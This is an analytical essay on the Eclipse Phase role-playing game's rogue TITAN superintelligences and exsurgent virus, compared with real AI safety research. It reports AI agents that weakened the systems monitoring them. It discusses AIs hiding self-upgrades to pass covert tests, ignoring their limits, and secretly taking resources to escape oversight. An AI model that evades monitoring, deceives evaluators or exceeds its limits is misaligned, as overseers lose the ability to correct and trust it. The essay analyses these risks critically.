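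Real AI research in 2026 has a form of self-improvement, but it still involves a company's staff and computers. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining one of the leading AI companies for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the game, by contrast, a program rewrites itself and secretly orders its own parts. The closer parallel to X-1 is in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), which reports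 two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them.

### Many minds in a lot of hardware

Cacophonous insists that the TITANs are individuals with their own origins and goals. Firewall examines wreckage to tell one from another, using their code, the firmware in their war machines and the way they behaved. It has three profiles for the TITANs that tracked nanotechnology weapons, but its analysts can't agree whether the profiles describe one TITAN, two that created a third, or nothing useful.

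These differences sometimes led TITAN forces to fight each other during the war. Cronus was interested in other AIs, and its machines defended AI laboratories against TITAN forces trying to destroy them. Headhunters, flying robots that cut off heads to collect the minds stored inside, swarmed Hyde Park in Chicago while thousands of people waited there to be evacuated by air. A squad of TITAN warbots then shot down hundreds of the headhunters. The warbots ignored the crowd and police gunfire, stepped on several people and left after 17 minutes. Cacophonous thinks they were protecting a particular person or, more likely, keeping that person's mind from the headhunters' owner.

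Many people escaped during the battle, so conflict between superintelligences can incidentally save lives. But it is poor protection, since the warbots would presumably have shot the crowd just as readily if ordered to. Cacophonous advises Firewall not to count on any TITAN faction being friendly.

A full TITAN mind also needs an enormous amount of equipment, which gives defenders something to attack. Cacophonous doubts that even a building full of the best servers could run one, and puts the minimum at thousands of linked servers, with fabricators to upgrade them. Hardly anything on that scale has survived the Fall. Myrmidon, the TITAN that led the assault on habitats near Earth, may have used a weapons platform as its main processor. Its direct involvement seems to have ended after transhuman forces partly destroyed the platform in battle, though it most likely had backups.

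The TITANs left in the solar system are mostly forks. Firewall grades them by how much of the original mind they keep. Betas are rare and badly damaged, and Firewall usually responds to a confirmed one with a tactical nuclear strike. Deltas, or fetches, are in many ways only as capable as a very good AGI and can pass for one in ordinary society. Firewall believes a fetch on Mars took over everyone in a gated community of corporate employees, controlled them like puppets, and used their company's resources to study aliens.

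A fetch can also upgrade itself if it has the resources and time, so it is a seed AI too. One that Firewall could easily beat this month might be much more dangerous in a year.

### Why some AIs are safe

The game also has superintelligences on humanity's side. According to the core rulebook, an organisation called the Singularity Foundation secretly created a group of friendly seed AIs, the Prometheans, before the Fall, and they helped protect people from the TITANs. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which had a similar name and purpose, was probably the model for the Foundation. The second edition gives the Prometheans more varied origins, some of them unknown. Firewall would quickly collapse without them, but only a few of its members know about them, and some of those don't trust them.

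Eclipse Phase's *The TITANs' Legacy*, also from the second edition, gives the fullest explanation of why the two groups differ. The Prometheans' makers designed them to think of themselves as transhuman and to work for all of transhumanity. The TITANs were "programmed with factionalism from the start" and built to protect one country and defeat its opponents. Unlike most AGIs, they were also not socialised with transhuman values.

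Some researchers take the idea of raising an AI well seriously. Barrett and Baum describe a proposal by Goertzel and a colleague to train an AI with reward and punishment as it grows, somewhat as parents bring up a child. This needs a soft takeoff, because the trainers wouldn't have time in a faster one. Before anyone switches an AI on, other researchers want a mathematical proof that its goals will stay safe as it improves. They worry that trainers will see good behaviour in training and wrongly assume it will continue elsewhere.

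Arenamontanus gave the upbringing theory some support in the *AI motivations* thread. He suggested that designers copy so much from human brains because this gives AGIs several motives, which keeps them from pursuing any single one obsessively. He also thought that training an AI to behave well was more resilient than giving it strict rules, which it could get around by redefining the terms. But training takes time and may fail. He mentioned testing many AIs, sometimes covertly, and keeping the best behaved. X-1 shows a weakness of this method, since an AI that has learned to hide its upgrades will do well on such tests.

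Upbringing doesn't explain much about why some AIs in the game are safe. Ordinary AGIs are about as intelligent as people, so they may be safe only because they can't overpower anyone. The Prometheans are the real test because they could, but the book doesn't explain what the Singularity Foundation did to make them friendly. Saying that their makers gave them good values mostly restates that they are friendly.

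The TITANs are weak evidence too, because they differed from the Prometheans in several ways at once. They had military goals and no socialisation, and many caught the alien virus. The second edition of Eclipse Phase even gives the cut-down forks of Prometheans and TITANs the same statistics, except that the Promethean forks don't carry the virus.

An upbringing among humans could well teach an AI what people value without making it care. The best example is Akonus, another TITAN. Its makers built it to understand and empathise with individual people, and the CIA had it interrogate captured minds. It may understand people better than they understand themselves, yet during the Fall it apparently ran sleeper agents and helped direct the forced uploading.

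Factional programming doesn't fully account for X-1 either. It explains why X-1 attacked a Chinese system, but not why it ignored its limits, which it did because they got in the way of its goal. An AI that worked for all of humanity could do the same if it decided that its overseers were slowing its efforts to rescue people. The theory lacks a reason for an AI to accept correction that makes its job harder, and the game never provides one.

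### An enemy without numbers

Eclipse Phase describes the TITANs as "inscrutable as the universe and as unstoppable as gravity". The second edition gives them no statistics, and they are as powerful as the gamemaster needs. Their full minds won't fit into an ordinary body, so players usually meet only their forks, puppets and machines.

That is sensible, because if a TITAN had a statistic such as a hacking skill of 99, some player would look for enough bonuses to beat it. A high number also wouldn't convey that a superintelligence is dangerous because it might find an approach nobody at the table has considered.

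A gamemaster of ordinary intelligence can't invent a superintelligent plan, but can listen to the players' plan and then decide that the TITAN saw it coming. This method suits Theia, which Firewall believes ran thousands of simulations and kept contingency plans for every setback. Players will feel outwitted, which the game needs, but they won't learn much about their chances against a real superintelligence, because the gamemaster decides how much they can win.

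## The exsurgent virus and the other threats

Many of the machines the TITANs left behind carry the exsurgent virus, which can infect people, AIs and robots. Its victims, called exsurgents, end up serving it, sometimes in bodies that no longer look remotely human. According to Cacophonous in Chuck's Eclipse Phase Wiki, TITAN war machines first spread the virus during the Fall as malicious software, and it soon took three other forms. Firewall counts all four as one virus because they are all extraordinarily complex and resilient, and adapt faster than any human technology.

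### Four forms of one infection

The rules for each form are in Eclipse Phase's core rulebook, which was still current when *X-Risks* came out. The digital virus breaks into a system as a skilled hacker would, leaves a copy of itself and attacks any mind running there. If it wins the dice roll, it controls the victim within about thirty seconds. The victim can only shut down, restart and try to win a second roll.

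The biological nanovirus consists of microscopic machines that spread like germs, through touch, breath, injection or food. They can survive for days in a room after an infected person leaves. They alter the victim's brain, and some versions also rewrite the victim's genes. A nanoplague is a swarm of similar machines that doesn't depend on biology, so it can rebuild robots and equipment as well as people, molecule by molecule. Networked fabricators, which make goods from digital blueprints, let the virus turn from software into a physical plague.

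A basilisk hack is a pattern of images or sounds that exploits how the brain processes sensory input. The rulebook compares it to the flashing lights that trigger epileptic seizures. Some hacks only cause vomiting, hallucinations or convulsions. Others rewrite the victim's mind, but this takes up to ten minutes of uninterrupted exposure, so a friend can prevent it by cutting off the signal in time. To resist, a character must roll under the sum of three mental scores, which gives someone with 15 in each about a 45% chance. A third type plants a single command, which the victim later carries out, believing it was their own idea. The comparison with epilepsy supports only the mildest of these effects, since flashing lights can't put new beliefs into a brain.

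The effects of infection depend on the strain. The haunting virus takes six months. For the first three, the victim becomes slightly more callous and scheming each week and usually notices nothing. Then the victim realises that something is wrong, but the virus interferes with any thought of getting help. Finally, the gamemaster takes control of the character from the player. The mindstealer strain does all this in minutes, and the xenomorph strain also turns the body into an alien creature. The Watts-MacLeod strain gives people psychic powers and seems otherwise harmless, though many suspect that the harm has yet to appear.

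The virus adapts to a species by working out how it communicates, breaking into its networks, absorbing what it knows about itself and using that to attack by other routes. The TITANs had collected humanity's research on the brain, and within months they and the virus had turned it into basilisk hacks. Medical nanomachines in the blood add 30 percentage points to a person's chance of resisting the biological form, but the rulebook predicts that some strain will eventually get past them. Cacophonous observes that the digital form behaves like an intelligent mind and concludes that the other forms must be just as intelligent. That doesn't follow, because an intelligent designer could make a very effective germ that doesn't think.

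Standard equipment can detect an active infection, but a dormant one is much harder to find. A victim who fights off the first attack may still infect others. Some strains can be treated, but treatment works only some of the time, so the usual response is to isolate the victim, erase the infected mind and restore the person from a backup.

The backup has to be older than the infection. With the haunting virus, any copy from the past three months may be suspect, so the restored person loses that time. Eclipse Phase's *The Exsurgent Virus*, from the second edition, makes backups even less safe, because the digital form seeks them out. Erasure also raises a moral problem, because early in a slow infection the victim thinks and feels much as before, and having an older copy doesn't obviously make it acceptable to destroy the infected one.

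### Where the virus came from

Cacophonous discusses three theories about the virus's origin. Many people think the TITANs made it as a weapon, which is also the official story in the inner system. Their machines spread it first, and Firewall often finds it in their equipment. But this shows only that the TITANs used the virus, and they could have found it rather than made it. Others suspect the American military, whose secret work on cyberweapons and nanotechnology might have produced it. Most of the records disappeared in the Fall, so nobody can rule this out, although the virus has a very different structure from any known American weapon.

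The third theory is that aliens made the virus. The xenomorph strain produces creatures so strange that they look like copies of actual alien life, and explorers have found traces of the virus on planets beyond the wormhole gates. But the TITANs also went through the gates and could have left those traces for people to find.

Cacophonous is most impressed by what the virus does to the TITANs. Infected machines behave self-destructively and put spreading the virus ahead of every other objective. Some mutate so much that other TITAN machines no longer recognise them and open fire. Cacophonous argues that if the TITANs had created the virus, they would surely have known how to vaccinate themselves.

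This is decent evidence, but makers can lose control of what they make, as the TITANs' builders already had, and a weapon designed to keep changing would be especially hard to control. The argument also gives no reason to prefer either of the other two theories, since a virus from an American laboratory could have destabilised the TITANs just as badly.

The core rulebook has explained the virus's origin to gamemasters since 2009, in a chapter that it warns players not to read, and the second edition keeps the explanation. An alien civilization older than the Sun made the virus. The game calls this civilization the ETI, for extraterrestrial intelligence, and suggests that it probably grew out of its own AI singularity. The ETI left dormant probes in every star system to watch for machines approaching superintelligence. The TITANs noticed extremely subtle puzzles, signs that some intelligence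 had tampered with the solar system, and sent drones to investigate. The drones found a buried device. When the TITANs tried to get into it, they released the digital virus, which reprogrammed them within days.

The rulebook also uses the ETI to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy so old and large shows no sign of other civilizations. Each species that builds a seed AI sets off the trap, and few survive. This explains the paradox better than runaway AI alone, because if AIs only destroyed their makers, the galaxy ought to contain many visible machine civilizations. Something that subverts each new AI would account for the absence of those civilizations too.

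### Is the Fall still a story about AI?

SF Encyclopedia describes the Fall as "a war against rogue AIs", but if the exsurgent virus caused the war, the Fall may be a poor warning about self-improving AI.

There is a good case that the TITANs were victims. Before the infection, according to the core rulebook, they were "neither benevolent nor hostile, but curious". Human governments were already at war over inequality and technologies they had failed to manage when the Americans brought the full TITAN system online. People kept fighting one another even after they understood the threat, and their nuclear strikes against the TITANs killed millions. The game's infection rules also support this view. A player must give up a character who succumbs completely, because the character's mind is no longer the same one. By that standard, the infected TITANs that attacked humanity were not quite the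 same minds as before either.

But the TITANs had escaped human control before they found the probe. Even in the rulebook's sympathetic account, they were secretly taking resources and starting government projects that officials mistook for legitimate ones. The rulebook says that only part of the system was active before the Fall, and that it acted purely in defence. But *The TITANs' Legacy*, from the second edition, says there is evidence that they were exceeding their limits to improve their own hardware years earlier, and that they pursued "their own private agenda" before the infection. The X-1 audit also suggests that they had escaped control by then.

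Self-improvement also set off the trap. The probe had been in place for millions of years, and people could have lived beside it indefinitely if they had never built a superintelligence. The virus was then able to do so much harm because the TITANs gave it humanity's medical research, control over human networks, and factories. Their secrecy probably made matters worse. The TITANs' behaviour changed completely within a few days, and overseers might have noticed if the TITANs had not already hidden what they were doing.

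Both editions therefore support reading the TITANs' growth and disobedience as an AI failure with no alien cause, unless a gamemaster uses one of the rumours that somebody helped them. The TITANs decided to kill or upload most of humanity after the infection, and neither edition establishes what they would have done without it. An AI that steals computers to learn more is dangerous, but it may never commit genocide.

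The virus also adds a danger that careful training can't remove, because it can rewrite an AI's goals afterward. The Prometheans' makers designed their goals with great care and let them grow gradually, yet many Prometheans succumbed to the virus or the TITANs during the war.

Gamemasters can change the balance by deciding why the ETI made the virus. Eclipse Phase's *The ETI*, from the second edition, offers six possible motives, five of them from the 2009 rulebook. The ETI may be eliminating rivals, in which case it cares about superintelligent machines and hardly notices their makers. It may be weeding out aggressive, fast-growing intelligences to encourage more cautious ones. The most relevant motive here is "enlightenment", in which the virus teaches the TITANs more about the universe instead of corrupting them, and they reason their way to uploading people by force. The Fall is then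 again about a superintelligence whose conclusions happen to be terrible for humans. In one of the second edition's optional rumours, some TITANs escaped infection.

In Noble Pigeon's thread *Encountering the ETI*, one player, Trappedinwikipedia, suggested that the TITANs uploaded people to save them from the virus because some of their original programming to protect humanity had survived. Noble Pigeon complained that if the ETI matters so much but characters can never meet it, the TITANs might as well have made the virus. That would make a simpler story about AI, but it would lose the possibility that the TITANs were themselves caught in a trap set by the ETI.

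### The Factors

The Factors, amoeba-like traders who visit the solar system, represent the risk of conflict with a stronger civilization, since a failed negotiation could start a war. They are the only other living civilization transhumanity has met, and nobody knows what they want. Posthuman Studios says in the second edition that the Factors conceal their military abilities and have at least one hidden facility in the solar system.

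According to the core rulebook, the Factors also built something like a seed AI and met the virus. They survived, though the virus changed them permanently. Their experience could be more useful to transhumanity than anything they sell. Firewall's most cautious members distrust the Factors and would rather avoid them. That might be safer in the short run, but it would leave transhumanity to work out on its own how to survive the virus.

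### Dangers from transhumanity itself

Exhumans are people who try to become posthuman through drastic and often untested changes to their bodies and minds. Neurodes want superintelligence, and some turn themselves into a large mass of brain tissue inside a shell, with four legs and a protective swarm of drones. Predators want to be at the top of the food chain. The second edition of Eclipse Phase describes them removing their own mercy and empathy, and releasing captives to hunt them. Predators mostly endanger isolated settlements, but a neurode that succeeded could be an existential threat, because a human mind that improves itself without limit might be as hard to stop as an AI.

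In *Exhuman outlook (I)*, a player called ScienceGuy wrote a more attractive creed for a character who secretly belongs to both Firewall and the exhumans. The character argues that building godlike machines was foolish because it put people at the machines' mercy. People should become the superior minds themselves, and then they could outclass many of the dangers they now face. But the plan begins with one specially enhanced person who will help the rest to follow. Until they catch up, the others are at that person's mercy, and that person may have damaged the part of their own mind that wanted to help.

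Chuck's Eclipse Phase Wiki includes Red Five Advanced Heuristics Lab in a list of lesser threats, without details. Heuristics are problem-solving shortcuts, so the name suggests AI research. The likely risk is that somebody builds another dangerous AI, though the name alone is weak evidence for this.

Doomsday cults pursue destruction deliberately. The Cult of the Destroyer, a sect from the Moon whose members have psychic powers, wants to help the TITANs finish what it believes the god Shiva intended. One Firewall member tells another in a chat that the cult had been making a drug in Mars orbit that might network psychic minds and greatly strengthen their powers. Its partners were gangsters who grew exsurgents and sold their parts as aphrodisiacs. Firewall had to restore its whole team from backups, and some cultists may have escaped. Such people are rare, but they can't be deterred because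 they want the world to end.

The same conversation covers a political risk that is harder to judge. A rich man may be holding the stored minds of famous people from Earth. If he revived them, they could reclaim shares in large companies and restart old nationalist movements. One speaker objects that keeping them in storage would be unethical, and the other asks whether starting a war would be better. These people have done nothing wrong, and a possible war is a weak reason to imprison them indefinitely.

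People who deny the official history of the Fall show how the spread of a belief can be dangerous. Some have tried to get past the satellites that enforce Earth's quarantine to find proof, and they could bring the virus back, whether or not it has already influenced their minds. Official secrecy helps the movement. Most governments still don't acknowledge that the virus exists, and humans really did cause much of the destruction, so the denialists are right that the public story is false. More openness might weaken the movement more than surveillance would.

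Inherited trauma is the slowest of these threats. The encyclopedia entry on post-apocalyptic stress syndrome traces the idea to indigenous peoples whose societies were destroyed by colonial powers. Survivors of the Fall lost their families, schools and doctors all at once, and many are too poor to get treatment, which makes their children more likely to suffer trauma too. Thousands of children are still in storage, and when they wake, the Fall will feel to them as if it had just happened. A group called the Long Quiet has concluded that transhumanity has already lost the will to live, and publicly encourages suicide.

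Those who call the syndrome an extinction threat point to falling birth rates and education spending, and rising violence and suicide. Poverty and displacement could produce the same trends without any inherited syndrome. Low birth rates are also less alarming in a society whose members can live indefinitely and restore one another from backups, though backups would help much less if people stopped wanting to be restored.
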